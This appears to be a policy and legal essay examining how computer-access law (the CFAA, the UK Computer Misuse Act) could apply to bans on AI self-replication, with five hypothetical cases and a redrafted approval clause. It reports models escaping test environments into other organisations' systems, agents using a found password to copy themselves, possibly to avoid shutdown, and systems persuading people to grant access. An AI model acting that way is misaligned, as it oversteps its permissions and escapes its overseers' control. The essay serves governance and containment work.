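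They advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and the risks considered. This is sensible. A good record can show that a company was careful, though it can also show that the company knew what might go wrong.

### Suing for carelessness

A victim who wants compensation could try suing under subsection (g) of the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues suggest that recklessness or foreseeability might support such a claim. But the subsection lets people sue only if they were harmed by a violation of the statute, so a plaintiff has to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard of proof. It also rules out suits under it for negligent software design, which is close to what a victim of an escaped model would want to allege.

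Ordinary negligence law is a better fit. The victim would need to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused it a loss, but would not need to prove anyone's intention. Smith's opinion in *Perplexity* expressly left tort claims open, and the companies disclosed the kind of facts that negligence suits rely on, such as a configuration error. However, many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as such a loss.

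A negligence suit also leaves enforcement to the victim. Two of the three organisations that Claude models entered did not know about it until Anthropic looked through its records. If a model copies itself onto its own developer's servers, there may be no outside victim to bring a suit.

Soon after the disclosures, Mishcon de Reya wrote (23 July) that it was unclear whether OpenAI would face any legal consequences, and Cohen and colleagues wrote (3 August) that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier AI models. A settlement or a decision not to prosecute would leave the question of intent unanswered.

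### The same gap in the UK

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, considered whether British prosecutors could do better under the CMA. Section 1 requires intent to get unauthorised access, and the firm saw no sign of that intent in OpenAI's account. If the complaint is that a company designed or contained its system carelessly, the Act is "less straightforward" to apply.

The British wording is wider than the American on who accessed the computer. A company that starts a test might well have caused an outside computer to perform a function, even if a model chose the computer. But the charge then fails on the mental element. Section 3 looks more promising because it covers recklessness, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised, which requires knowing that it is happening.

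Mishcon de Reya describes this as a potential gap in the legislation and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of causing real harm. Such an offence would resemble laws on dangerous dogs or unsafe factories more than hacking laws, because it would punish the failure to keep the system under control, regardless of what the system then did.

### Who answers for a copy, and for what?

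A rule such as "no AI system shall copy itself" names the system but no person. If *Perplexity* is any guide, a court would treat the system as a tool. Because a court cannot fine or imprison a tool, it would have to find a person to hold responsible. If a legislature added the rule to a criminal code without specifying a mental element, judges would probably require one anyway, as they often do for serious crimes. The most likely requirements, intention and knowledge, would exclude most of the accidents that the rule's supporters fear.

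Two of the 2026 bills show how drafters might specify who is responsible and what mental state, if any, the law requires. Khanna's planned bill on self-improvement would punish people who *knowingly* deploy an unauthorized system. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to report even if no employee had done anything wrong.

The choice of mental element would decide many cases. Suppose a developer's staff test a system in an environment they believe is sealed, and the system starts a copy of itself outside it.

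| Mental element | Is the developer liable? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intention that the system copy itself | No | Covers almost no accidents |
| Knowledge that it is copying itself | Only if staff found out and let it continue | Rewards developers who do not monitor |
| Recklessness | Yes, if staff knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Makes staff wary of writing risks down |
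| Negligence | Yes, if a careful developer would have prevented the copy | Requires an agreed standard of care for containing AI systems |
| None (strict liability) | Yes | Punishes careful developers along with careless ones |

Legislators could combine these standards by reserving prison for people who intend or know about the copying, fining companies for recklessness or negligence, and imposing strict liability for failing to report a copy. A company that discovered an unapproved copy would then have a reason to disclose it promptly, as long as the penalty for not reporting it was heavier than the penalty for the accidental copying. Environmental and workplace safety laws often combine penalties in this way.

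Naming the responsible person is harder when several companies are involved. One may have trained the model, another may run it as a service, and a customer may have given it the task and a cloud account. A drafter who followed *Perplexity* might choose whoever's computer sent the command to start the copy, but companies could then shift responsibility to customers by moving some software onto the customers' machines. It would be safer to put the duty on whoever has the practical power to stop the system from copying itself. That is usually the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers. If anyone can download the model's weights, it is the person running the model, who may not know the rule exists.

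## Does the comparison hold? Protecting an owner and protecting the public

Computer access law can help to predict disputes over AI copying only if the two kinds of rule are alike in the relevant ways. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. Both rules define the wrong by missing permission.
2. The long disputes over access came from that structure, not from accidents of American law.
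3. Approval clauses, in their current wording, lack whatever would settle those disputes.

If all three premises are true, people who apply an approval clause will probably argue about much the same things as the courts did. This is an inference, and each premise is open to a serious objection.

### What an owner's consent can do

Both rules make permission the test, but permission serves a different purpose in each. Access law mainly protects whoever controls the computer or the data. In South Australia, for example, access to data is unauthorised unless the person accessing it owns it or has the owner's express or implied licence, according to the state's Law Handbook. A company that hires someone to break into its own network is not wronged, because it agreed to the break-in.

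People who want to ban unapproved replication are worried about the public. Suppose a company approves ten thousand copies of a system on rented servers in several countries and has no reliable way to shut them down. The company has complied with the approval clause, but the public is no safer than if the system had decided to make the copies itself. A single unapproved copy on a sealed test machine breaks the rule but may endanger nobody.

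The organisers of the Global Call define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", but their example on copying exempts authorized copying. The definition and the example are consistent only if authorization makes the copying less dangerous, and the operator's agreement may not do that.

The clause has a reasonable defence. The IDAIS statement responds to fears of losing control of AI systems, and a system that has to ask before it copies itself is at least partly under someone's control. The person who approves a copy also knows that it exists. Approval is then a safety check, and its value depends on whether that person understands the request and can stop the copies later. Neither proposal requires that understanding or ability, so an engineer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of requests a day would satisfy both.

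Access law also affects people other than owners. The database that Van Buren searched held information about drivers, who had no say in who could look at it. If his department had allowed private searches, he would have had permission under any reading of the CFAA, and any real undercover officer he looked up would have been just as exposed. Privacy law can give people in that position some protection, but there may be much less law to protect the public when an operator approves a dangerous copy.

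The comparison is more useful for predicting what people will argue about than for deciding how judges should rule. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook could overrule its users because it owned the servers. If a ban on AI self-copying were meant to protect the public, a judge would need a different reason for choosing between a developer's objection and a customer's approval.

### Permission from a public authority

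When an activity endangers outsiders, legislators often let an official body decide whether to allow it. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which regulates the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), is a close comparison because GMOs also make copies of themselves. Its preamble warns that released organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. Even a seed company that owns a modified plant needs official consent to grow it in an open field.

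Under the directive as adopted in 2001, a company that wants to run a field trial must first assess the environmental risks and send the national authority a dossier that includes plans for monitoring and emergencies. The authority normally has 90 days to reply. The company may begin only with written consent, and it must follow any conditions. If it learns of new risks, or the release changes in a way that could affect safety, it must take protective measures and tell the authority, which can suspend or end the trial. Selling the organism requires a separate consent.

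| Question | Computer access in the US | GMO directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give permission? | Usually the computer's owner, though courts have disagreed about account holders | The national authority; other member states can object to a sale |
| Does purpose matter? | Not if the person may obtain the information at all (*Van Buren*) | Yes; selling a GMO for a new purpose requires a new application |
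| When does permission end? | Often when the owner clearly withdraws it | After ten years at most for a first consent to sell; the authority can end a trial early |

A 90-day procedure would be too slow for approving individual AI copies, which a system can make in minutes. The directive lets an authority accept one application for several releases of the same organism, for the same purpose and within a set period. A licence for AI copying could similarly cover a class of copies, with limits on their number and location.

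The directive also separates release from contained use, defining a deliberate release as an introduction into the environment without specific containment measures to limit contact with people and nature. A drafter could similarly let the operator decide on copying inside a closed data centre and require a licence for copying anywhere else. That would fit the danger more closely than a rule that treats all copies alike, although OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had thought was closed.

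A licence is only as reliable as the judgment of the authority that grants it, and governments may disagree with one another. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, a member state may provisionally restrict a GMO on its territory even after the product has received consent. Withdrawing consent also does not bring back seeds that have already spread.

The organisers of the Global Call expect national bodies to license advanced AI, and Khanna's planned bill would let a federal agency approve self-improvement. But the two replication clauses require only "human" approval or authorization. Neither distinguishes a public authority's permission from a customer's.

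### Was the trouble American?

Many of the broadest readings of the CFAA came from lawsuits by employers against former employees, or by companies against competitors. Mayer (2016), in *Cybercrime Litigation*, examined 325 civil filings from 2012. Half involved a claim against an employee, consultant or contractor, 30% involved one against a competitor, and only 12% were against strangers. Mayer recommended that Congress repeal the right to sue, partly because it pressures courts to read the statute broadly. An approval clause that only the authorities could enforce would perhaps avoid most of this problem.

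The criminal cases make this less likely. Of 133 defendants in Mayer's data on prosecutions, 48% were employees, consultants or contractors of the victim. About half of the defendants had not bypassed any technical barrier. Mayer also found 21 defendants who had misused valid logins to government systems, and 12 of them worked in law enforcement, as Van Buren did. Prosecutors were bringing cases about the limits of an insider's permission independently of the disputes between competing travel companies.

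Criminal litigation also began to grow about a decade before civil litigation, which suggests to Mayer that prosecutors first made broad uses of the statute possible. Kerr puts more of the blame on civil suits. Both could be right, since prosecutors may have brought the early cases while civil judges wrote many of the opinions that stretched the word "authorization".

The UK is a better test, because its Act defines unauthorised access and gives companies no right to sue. British judges still had to decide in *Bignell* and *Allison* how far an insider's permission went, but they took only two years to correct a mistake that American courts might have argued over for twenty. A rule based on permission seems to raise these questions wherever it applies. They lasted much longer in the United States because the statute does not define "authorization", companies can sue, and the dozen appeals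 courts do not bind one another.

Legislators who foresee a dispute can sometimes settle it with one sentence in the statute. Australia's Cybercrime Act of 2001, as reproduced by the Council of Europe, provides that an "ulterior purpose" does not by itself make access unauthorised. The US Supreme Court reached roughly the same result twenty years later, after a great deal of litigation. The Australian text still leaves room to argue about what a person is "entitled" to do, and its rule on purpose may be the wrong one for AI copying.

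The evidence for the second premise is therefore fairly good, though it comes from three countries with a shared legal tradition. Courts elsewhere may have found permission easier to handle.

### What the word "explicit" settles

The replication proposals are stricter than the CFAA in one important respect. They require "explicit" approval, which rules out implied consent, access by default and Wu's presumption in favour of AI agents.

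Other disputes would remain. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that starts another copy whenever customers wait more than two seconds for an answer. She has explicitly approved the rule but has not looked at any particular copy. If the system slows down its own answers to trigger the rule, it is unclear whether she has approved the extra copies. The word "explicit" specifies only how a person must give permission, which leaves open who may give it, how much it covers, whether a trick invalidates it and when it ends.

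The EU's GMO directive also uses consent, along with other requirements. It lets separate EU rules govern trials of certain medicines only if those rules require "explicit consent prior to release", a risk assessment and a monitoring plan, and provide for new information about risks. Less depends on the word "consent" there because the other requirements determine much of what it means.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that self-replication may be easier to define than power seeking because it involves "identifiable actions and outcomes". That is probably true of the copying itself, since a server's records can show that someone or something moved a file and started a program. But in *Van Buren*, the records showed exactly what Van Buren had searched for and nobody disputed them. The case reached the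 Supreme Court because people disagreed about his permission.

The third premise is therefore only partly true. It is also a little unfair to the proposals, which state principles and leave the definitions for later.

### Copying, or being able to copy

The basic access offences are conduct rules, since a person who knows how to break into a bank's computers commits no access offence until he tries. Both replication clauses are worded as capability rules, because they forbid systems "able to" copy themselves or "capable of" doing so without permission. A regulator who enforced that wording could act before a system copied itself. The regulator would have to decide what the system could do, rather than whether a past act had permission, so someone would have to test the system before release.

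The word "able" is unclear when a system has the skill to copy itself but its developer's controls would stop it. If the skill is enough, the rule may ban models that people already use. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) showed that several models could break into a vulnerable server and install working copies of themselves, which then did the same to new targets. Human approval would also hardly matter on this reading, because a system that can copy itself with permission usually has the skill to do so without it.

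If the rule takes controls into account, the developer must build the system and its surroundings so that no copy can start until a person agrees. This interpretation makes better sense of the proposals. It resembles the code-based reading of the CFAA, except that the barrier must hold. A hacker who gets past a weak password still commits a crime under the CFAA, but under a capability rule the developer would be in violation for relying on that password.

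This approach would avoid many arguments about what an engineer meant by a past instruction. Her employer would still have to decide whose approval the software accepts and for how many copies. But it would be better to decide this when engineers write the specification, before any disputed copying has happened.

Proving that a system will not cross a red line is the harder problem. IDAIS would put that burden on developers, who would have to meet it through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The OECD site's post compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before starting a reactor. But the post concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not meet such a standard. They would have to show that the system behaves safely for practically any input, including inputs from people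 trying to make it misbehave.

Tests of replication can also disagree. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from 2025. Black and colleagues tested models on separate tasks needed for replication and found that the models fell short. Pan and colleagues used fewer but more integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that models could replicate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents similarly uneven results for two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks. Newer models are much more capable, but a regulator would still have to choose a test, and the choice could decide whether a model was legal. A model that fails a test may still be able to copy itself with better tools or another attempt, so a failure is less informative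 than a success.

Capability rules can also become very broad. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the US and the UK have proposed bans on superintelligent AI. The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, would also ban any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors attributed this capacity to current models in their own press release. The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

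Covering current models is not necessarily a flaw, since the sponsors want to pause advanced development anyway. The phrase "could lead to" is a bigger problem, because almost any advance in AI could lead to a more powerful system later. A developer would struggle to tell where the ban ended. American judges had a similar worry about the CFAA, but they could narrow the law by asking whether a person had access to the files. An equally simple way to narrow "could" is hard to think of.

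### Thirty-five years of correction

In the 35 years between the CFAA and *Van Buren*, judges worked out the meaning of authorization case by case. This was slow and hard on defendants in parts of the country where courts read the law broadly. But it was mostly tolerable for computer owners, because a company that lost in court could change its passwords, restrict its databases and sue under another law.

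Case-by-case correction is less suitable for copies that nobody can recall. Suppose an appeals court needs three years to decide whether an engineer's instruction covered a system's fiftieth copy. By then, that copy may have made others on machines that nobody has identified. The post on the OECD's site argues that fines and criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". This goes too far, because the prospect of a large fine can persuade a company to be careful beforehand, even though a court's judgment cannot retrieve a copy afterwards.

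If the approval clause were a criminal law, courts applying the rule of lenity would tend to treat copies whose approval was unclear as approved until legislators fixed the wording. That is fair to a person facing prison, but it is a poor way to decide whether the copies should keep running. A legislature could separate the two questions by letting a regulator order a shutdown without proving a crime.

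An operator can easily delete extra copies on its own servers, so courts could probably take their time over disputes about them. The case for deciding in advance is much stronger when a system could reach machines its operator does not control.

Rules that apply before release would need correction too, and perhaps more often, because a test designed for this year's models may be of little use next year. The GMO directive deals with uncertainty through a "step by step" principle. Companies reduce containment and increase the scale of a release gradually, and only if earlier results support the next step. An AI developer might run ten copies in a closed cluster, then a hundred, and only later use another provider's servers. A regulator could change the conditions after each step, while there were still few copies.

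The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before certain AI systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that entered other organisations' systems did so during the companies' own tests, so a check required only before public release, and not before use, would have been too late. Someone still has to run a system to find out whether it can copy itself, so a rule on conduct would still have to govern that test.

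## An approval clause tested on five cases

The sample clause tested here is "No AI system may copy itself without explicit human authorization." No bill or treaty contains this sentence. It is close to the Global Call's example, but it forbids the copying itself rather than the building of a system that could do it. *AI red lines* (2025), a World Economic Forum piece by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and other members of a Forum council on AI, similarly says that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". It also says that a red line should describe behaviour that is well defined and measurable. The sample clause falls short of that standard mainly because of the word "authorization". American courts and scholars have offered four readings of the word, and the UK Parliament has defined it.

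The people, companies and numbers in these cases are fictional. The verdicts are inferences from computer access law, since no court has applied a clause like this one.

1. In January an engineer sets a rule that starts more copies of a customer-service system when traffic rises, up to a maximum of 500. In August the company launches a product, and the service grows from 40 running copies to 400 in an afternoon without anyone looking at it.
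2. An engineer approves ten copies of a new version in writing, "for load testing only". The system starts them and immediately uses them to answer customers.
3. A company tells its system in writing to make no more copies. At that moment 200 copies are running. The company forgets to change a setting that keeps at least 200 running, so when six crash overnight, six replacements start.
4. A customer runs an agent whose weights anyone may download. She tells it to put one copy of itself on a server she rents, and it does. The cloud host's terms forbid software that installs itself.
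5. An agent that is fixing a bug finds a password for starting new copies, in a file that a contractor left behind 14 months earlier. Nobody meant the agent to have it, but no written rule mentions it. The password works, and the agent starts one copy on its operator's own servers.

The table assumes that the system "copied itself" in every case, and it leaves aside the word "explicit" for the moment.

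| Case | Code-based | Contract-based | Agency-based | Norms-based | UK definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth from 40 to 400 copies | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized |
| 2. Test copies that serve customers | Authorized | Unauthorized | Authorized | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3. The 200 copies already running | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized |
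| 3. The six replacements | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| 4. Customer agrees, host's terms forbid | Authorized | Unauthorized | Authorized | Unclear | Unclear |
| 5. Copy started with a found password | Unclear | Authorized | Depends on the agent's aim | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |

The code-based reading does not clearly forbid any of this copying. The contract-based reading is stricter, but it permits the copy made with the found password, which would probably worry people most.

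### From 40 copies to 400

Cloud providers sell automatic scaling as a standard service. *Auto scaling policy overview*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how its version works. A customer chooses a measure of demand and a target, such as 70 requests a minute for each *instance*, or rented server. AWS's software adds and removes servers to stay close to that target. If each server holds one copy of the model, 2,800 requests a minute require 40 copies, and 28,000 require 400. The software also limits how fast it adds servers, with a default "cooldown" of 300 seconds.

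All five tests permit the growth in case 1. The software did what the engineer had set it to do, nobody broke a written term, and the copies served the company's customers in the way such companies normally serve them. Under the UK definition, the company was entitled to control the copying and had consented to it through its engineer.

The word "explicit" makes the case a little harder, because nobody considered the 41st copy or the 400th. But an engineer has to enter a minimum and a maximum before AWS will create a scaling policy, and entering a maximum of 500 is fairly explicit permission for 500 copies. AWS enforces no upper limit on the maximum, though, and entering 100,000 to avoid thinking about it would be less convincing as explicit permission. The approval would also be open to dispute if the company had switched to a newer model in June, because a court that followed *Allison*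 might hold that the January approval covered only the old one.

One could also argue that the system did not copy *itself*, because the model only answered customers' questions while separate software counted the requests and started the copies. On the most natural reading, the sample clause does not apply to case 1. That would change if the company let the model adjust its own scaling settings, which would be convenient.

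### Test copies put to work

In case 2 the engineer approved copying "for load testing only", and the system ignored that limit. After *Van Buren*, an American court that treated approval as all-or-nothing would probably disregard the limit. Under the contract-based reading, the copying would be unauthorized because it broke the engineer's written terms. Under agency law as the judge applied it in *Citrin*, authorization ends with disloyalty, and a system that helps its operator's customers has not obviously turned against the operator.

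Norms give no clear answer, since some companies would welcome the extra capacity and others would never let customers use an untested version. The UK verdict is doubtful for another reason. *Allison* treats "kind" of access as reading, altering or copying, regardless of purpose. But a judge who followed Mr Justice Jack in *Lennon* would consider what the engineer would have said if the system had asked her, and she would probably have refused.

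The result also depends on timing. Suppose the ten copies spend four days on the test and only then start answering customers. The system made them for the purpose the engineer had approved, and the clause does not regulate what a copy does later. Even a judge who enforced every written limit would struggle to find a violation. Anyone who wanted more copies could therefore request them for a harmless purpose and change their work afterwards.

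### Replacements after approval ends

The 200 copies in case 3 were lawful when the system made them, and nothing in the sample clause requires anyone to stop them.

The replacements are harder because the company gave two conflicting instructions. Its message ended approval, but its software setting still called for 200 copies. Such settings are common. AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?* describes a minimum size for a group of servers, which the service never lets the group fall below. The setting decides the case under the code-based reading, but the message does under the other tests. In agency law, for example, a principal can withdraw even a perfectly loyal agent's authority. Under the UK definition the company's consent had ended, but the basic offence also requires a person who knows that, and everyone at the company may have been asleep.

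By morning, 194 lawful copies and six unlawful ones are doing identical work on the same servers. Treating them differently is hard to defend as a safety measure. The company could have avoided this by lowering the service's maximum number of copies instead of sending a message. According to AWS, customers can shrink a service manually this way, which ends permission for new copies and removes existing ones in a single step.

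### The customer agrees and the host objects

The customer in case 4 rented the server, the server accepted the agent's command, and the agent was doing what she had told it to do. The host's terms are the only obstacle, so the contract-based reading is the only one that clearly forbids the copy. People who rent servers generally expect to choose their own software, but hosts ban some uses, and there is little settled custom about software that installs itself.

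Amazon's suit against Perplexity began with a similar disagreement. It was the first case in which a court applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whose permission counted.

The UK definition separates consent to copy the weights from consent to use the machine. The developer published the weights, so it presumably consented to people copying them. It is less clear who can consent to the use of the machine, because the host runs the hardware while the customer decides what to install on the part she rents. Either could claim to be responsible for the machine.

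A literal reader of the sample clause would conclude much more quickly that the copy is lawful, because the customer is human and explicitly agreed.

### A password in an old file

Case 5 is the most plausible of the five after automatic scaling, given what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during tests. On Kerr's original account of the code-based reading, posing as another user bypasses a barrier, so using the contractor's password would be unauthorized. But the judges in *Durenleau* gave little weight to a borrowed password when both employees already had access to the company's systems, and this agent was already working inside its operator's systems. Under the contract-based reading, the copy is authorized only because nobody had foreseen the problem and written a rule against it. Under the agency-based reading, the copy is authorized if the agent copied itself to fix the bug faster,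 but not if it did so to survive a shutdown.

The other two tests give better answers. Most people understand that a key left in a drawer is not an invitation to use it. Under the UK definition, a working password does not replace consent from someone entitled to give it. The word "explicit" supports the same result, since nobody explicitly authorized this copy.

Whether anyone is responsible for it is a separate matter. According to ZwillGen, the Ninth Circuit observed in the *Perplexity* case that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. The sample clause names no person, so a court would have almost no guidance in deciding who is responsible.

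### Redrafting: what counts as a copy

A longer clause could settle many of these disputes. The wording below is one attempt, and its numbers and time limits are only examples. "Operator" means whoever has the practical power to stop the system from copying itself.

> An AI system copies itself if it starts another running copy, stores a copy that could run, moves itself to another machine, or causes any of these to happen. The form of the copy does not matter.

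Running copies can be counted. AWS lets customers set the number of "runtime copies" of a model to deploy, each of which can answer requests. Its *InferenceComponentRuntimeConfigSummary* reference page lists the number of copies a customer has requested separately from the number currently deployed. The draft counts copies rather than servers because one server may hold several copies, and one copy of a very large model may need several servers.

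UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990, Section 17* (1990) treats moving a program to another storage medium the same as copying it. This matters for AI because a system could transfer itself to an unknown server and delete the original, leaving the number of copies unchanged. The section also covers a program output from a computer in any form, even one that isn't ready to run. A similar rule would cover weights that a system had compressed or encrypted. The Act also counts part of a program as a program, and a drafter worried about a system sending out its weights in fifty pieces might borrow that rule too.

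This part answers the argument that a stored file, or a move, is not a copy. But the definition also covers much harmless activity, since a computer copies the weights into memory every time it starts the model. It leaves out new systems of similar or greater abilities, which IDAIS counts as copies. Abilities are hard to compare, so a separate rule on training seems better. Until one exists, a system could train a close equivalent of itself without breaking this clause.

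### Who may approve

> Only a person the operator has named in advance may approve copying, and only after seeing how many copies the system will make, where and for what work. Approval obtained by deception does not count. Copying onto machines that the operator cannot shut down also needs a licence from the regulator.

If the clause names who can approve copying, approval from just any human isn't enough. But a thief who stole the weights could get around this, because he would have the practical power to stop the stolen system and could name himself as an approver. The clause should therefore add that nobody can become an operator by theft.

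The requirement to see the details responds to a worry that experts raised at a London meeting in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion. Some expected governments and AI companies to try to get around a red line by invoking national security and arguing that "superficial human oversight is sufficient". They also thought capable models might persuade people to give them access to computers or acquire resources for them. The rule on deception covers lies, including the kind the Bignells told a police computer operator, but not a system that tells the truth very persuasively, and it is difficult to see how a legal definition could cover that.

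Licences take the most dangerous decisions away from the company that profits from the copies. Two of the 2026 bills would create bodies that could issue such licences. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a federal department that would also receive companies' plans before development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Khanna's planned agency would license both training and deployment, and Stan reports that independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would answer directly to it. These auditors could check whether the named approvers read the requests or just clicked through them.

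These requirements take time to meet. If a company's only approver is on holiday, the company cannot make copies outside its existing approvals. Naming fifty approvers would avoid that delay, but it would also give a persuasive AI system fifty people it could try to talk into approving a copy.

### What an approval covers

> An approval must state the version of the system, whether the copies will run or only be stored, how many may exist at one time, the machines they may use, the work they may do, and an end date within one year. A copy that is outside these limits or does other work is unapproved.

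The last sentence resolves the dispute in case 2. It regulates what copies do after they start, so it no longer matters whether the system intended them for other work when it made them. Logs usually record which requests each copy handled, which makes compliance easier to check than motive. The drawback is that if customers suddenly need help and the only free copies are reserved for testing, the operator must leave them idle or get a new approval first.

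The limit applies to the number of copies running at one time because a limit on the total number started would make ordinary scaling impossible. Suppose the service in case 1 grew from 40 copies to 400 every afternoon and shrank back every night. It would start 360 copies a day and 10,800 in a 30-day month, though it never ran more than 400 at once.

Companies may respond by asking for far more copies than they need. The regulator could require an explanation for any maximum above, say, twice the previous year's peak. AWS already advises customers to test their settings with the traffic they expect, so a careful operator should have some basis for the maximum it requests.

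The end date is the part of the clause most likely to prohibit harmless conduct. With a limit of six months instead of a year, the January approval in case 1 would have expired before the August launch, and 360 ordinary copies would have been unlawful because nobody had renewed the approval.

### How approval ends

> Approval ends on its end date, or earlier if an approver or the regulator withdraws it. The operator must then block new copies, including replacements, at once and shut down running copies within 24 hours. It must keep one sealed copy and the logs for investigators. A copy on another company's machine must also stop if that company demands it in writing.

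Under this text, all 200 copies in case 3 would have to stop, and the operator could not leave a contradictory setting in place. The duty does nothing if the operator cannot shut its system down. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would address that for large AI companies, which could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for lacking a way to do so, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

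Rep. Lieu's office says his bill would also let regulators start with milder measures, such as slowing a model down or limiting access to it. An approval clause may need the same flexibility. A day's notice could be too short for a hospital that depends on some of the 200 copies, and far too long for copies that are trying to spread. The regulator should be able to extend the deadline for the hospital and order an immediate stop when copies are trying to spread.

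The sealed copy avoids a conflict with another part of the bill, which would require companies to preserve the model's weights and other records after certain incidents. An operator that deleted everything to comply with the approval clause might destroy that evidence. Storing a dangerous system is risky, but investigators may have no other way to find out why it copied itself.

The written demand is meant for hosts like the one in case 4. As in *Power Ventures*, a specific letter has legal effect but general terms of service do not, so cloud companies cannot create offences by editing their websites. But a host that banned self-installing software for good safety reasons would have to find each copy before it could object.

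### Who is liable

> An operator must pay a fine if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent unapproved copies, or fails to report one within 72 hours of discovering it. A person commits a crime by letting a system copy itself while knowing that the copy is unapproved, or by disabling a control on copying while reckless about the result. It does not matter which machine the person had in mind.

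Naming the operator means a court doesn't have to decide who "caused" the copy. Otherwise, a court that followed *Perplexity* might blame an unwanted copy on whichever customer typed the last instruction.

The offence of disabling a control resembles part of Khanna's plan, which according to Stan would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. Turning off a control is one person's specific act, so it is easier to prove than what somebody expected a model to do. But engineers sometimes turn controls off to repair or test them. The word "reckless" should protect those who take sensible precautions, though some will still hesitate before a necessary repair.

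The final sentence of this part comes from Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, whose basic offence does not require the accused to have had any particular computer, program or data in mind. An employee who knew that a system was making unapproved copies could therefore not escape liability by saying she did not know where they would end up.

A duty of reasonable care covers accidents, which the criminal offences mostly would not. But unless a regulator publishes standards, the meaning of reasonable care would be uncertain for years. People who run downloaded models at home would also be operators, and a standard written for a large laboratory would make little sense for them.

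### Exemptions for routine work and research

> Three kinds of copies need no separate approval: temporary copies that a computer makes to run the system, backups that only a person can start, and copies that scaling software starts within an approved maximum, if the AI system cannot change that software's settings. Researchers may let a system copy itself inside a closed network, up to 20 copies at a time, if they tell the regulator beforehand and can shut down every copy.

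The first exemption lets companies keep serving customers without a person approving every server. Its most important condition is that the AI system must be unable to change the scaling settings. Participants at the London meeting suggested going further, according to The Future Society, by denying advanced models any direct access to the hardware that hosts them and any access to large cloud computing services. That would be safer but would also rule out the agents that companies now use to manage their servers. Even the narrower condition may be hard to check, because an agent with permission to edit one configuration file can sometimes change others.

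Safety researchers need the second exemption because a good test of whether a model can copy itself may require letting it try. However, people could misuse the exemption by calling other copying research, and the OpenAI incident showed that a test environment may be less closed than its owner thinks. The exemption should therefore cover only copies inside the network, however worthwhile the experiment.

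A clause this long also loses some of the appeal of a red line. Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum want red lines to apply consistently across places and times, and to forbid things that are obviously unacceptable. Few people would find a late renewal or an eleventh test copy obviously unacceptable. Governments could put the short sentence in a treaty and the details in national law, but an operator might then move its copies to whichever country had the loosest rules.

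### The five cases again

| Case | Result under the redraft | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth from 40 to 400 copies | Lawful, if the January approval has the required details | Whether the model could change the scaling settings |
| 2. Test copies that serve customers | Unapproved | Where testing ends and serving customers begins |
| 3. Approval ends while 200 copies run | No replacements, and all copies must stop within 24 hours | What an operator must do about copies it cannot reach |
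| 4. Customer agrees, host's terms forbid | Lawful until the host demands in writing that the copy stop | Whether the customer completed a valid approval |
| 5. Copy started with a found password | Unapproved, and the operator must report it | Whether the operator took reasonable care |

The customer in case 4 is the operator, because she runs the agent and can switch off the rented server. She would have to name herself as approver and write down the limits, even for one copy. Most people who download a model won't know about this duty, so a regulator might sensibly exempt small numbers of copies on machines that the user controls. That would make the law fairer, but it could also exempt thousands of users who each ran a few copies of a dangerous model.

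Case 2 is still open to dispute. Companies often test a new version by sending it a small share of their customers' requests. If the engineer approved the ten copies for "testing", she may have meant that, or she may have meant testing with artificial traffic only. The redraft requires her to describe the work, but it can't ensure that her description is precise. A description such as "load testing with simulated requests" would have prevented the dispute.

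The redraft only partly settles case 5. The copy is plainly unapproved, and an operator that discovers it and stays silent for more than 72 hours must pay a fine. Whether the operator must pay the fine for carelessness depends on facts that the case does not give. An operator that searched its files for stray passwords every month and missed one has a reasonable defence, while an operator that never looked probably has none. If nobody at the company knew about the password or the copy, nobody has committed a crime, even if the agent made the copy to avoid being switched off.
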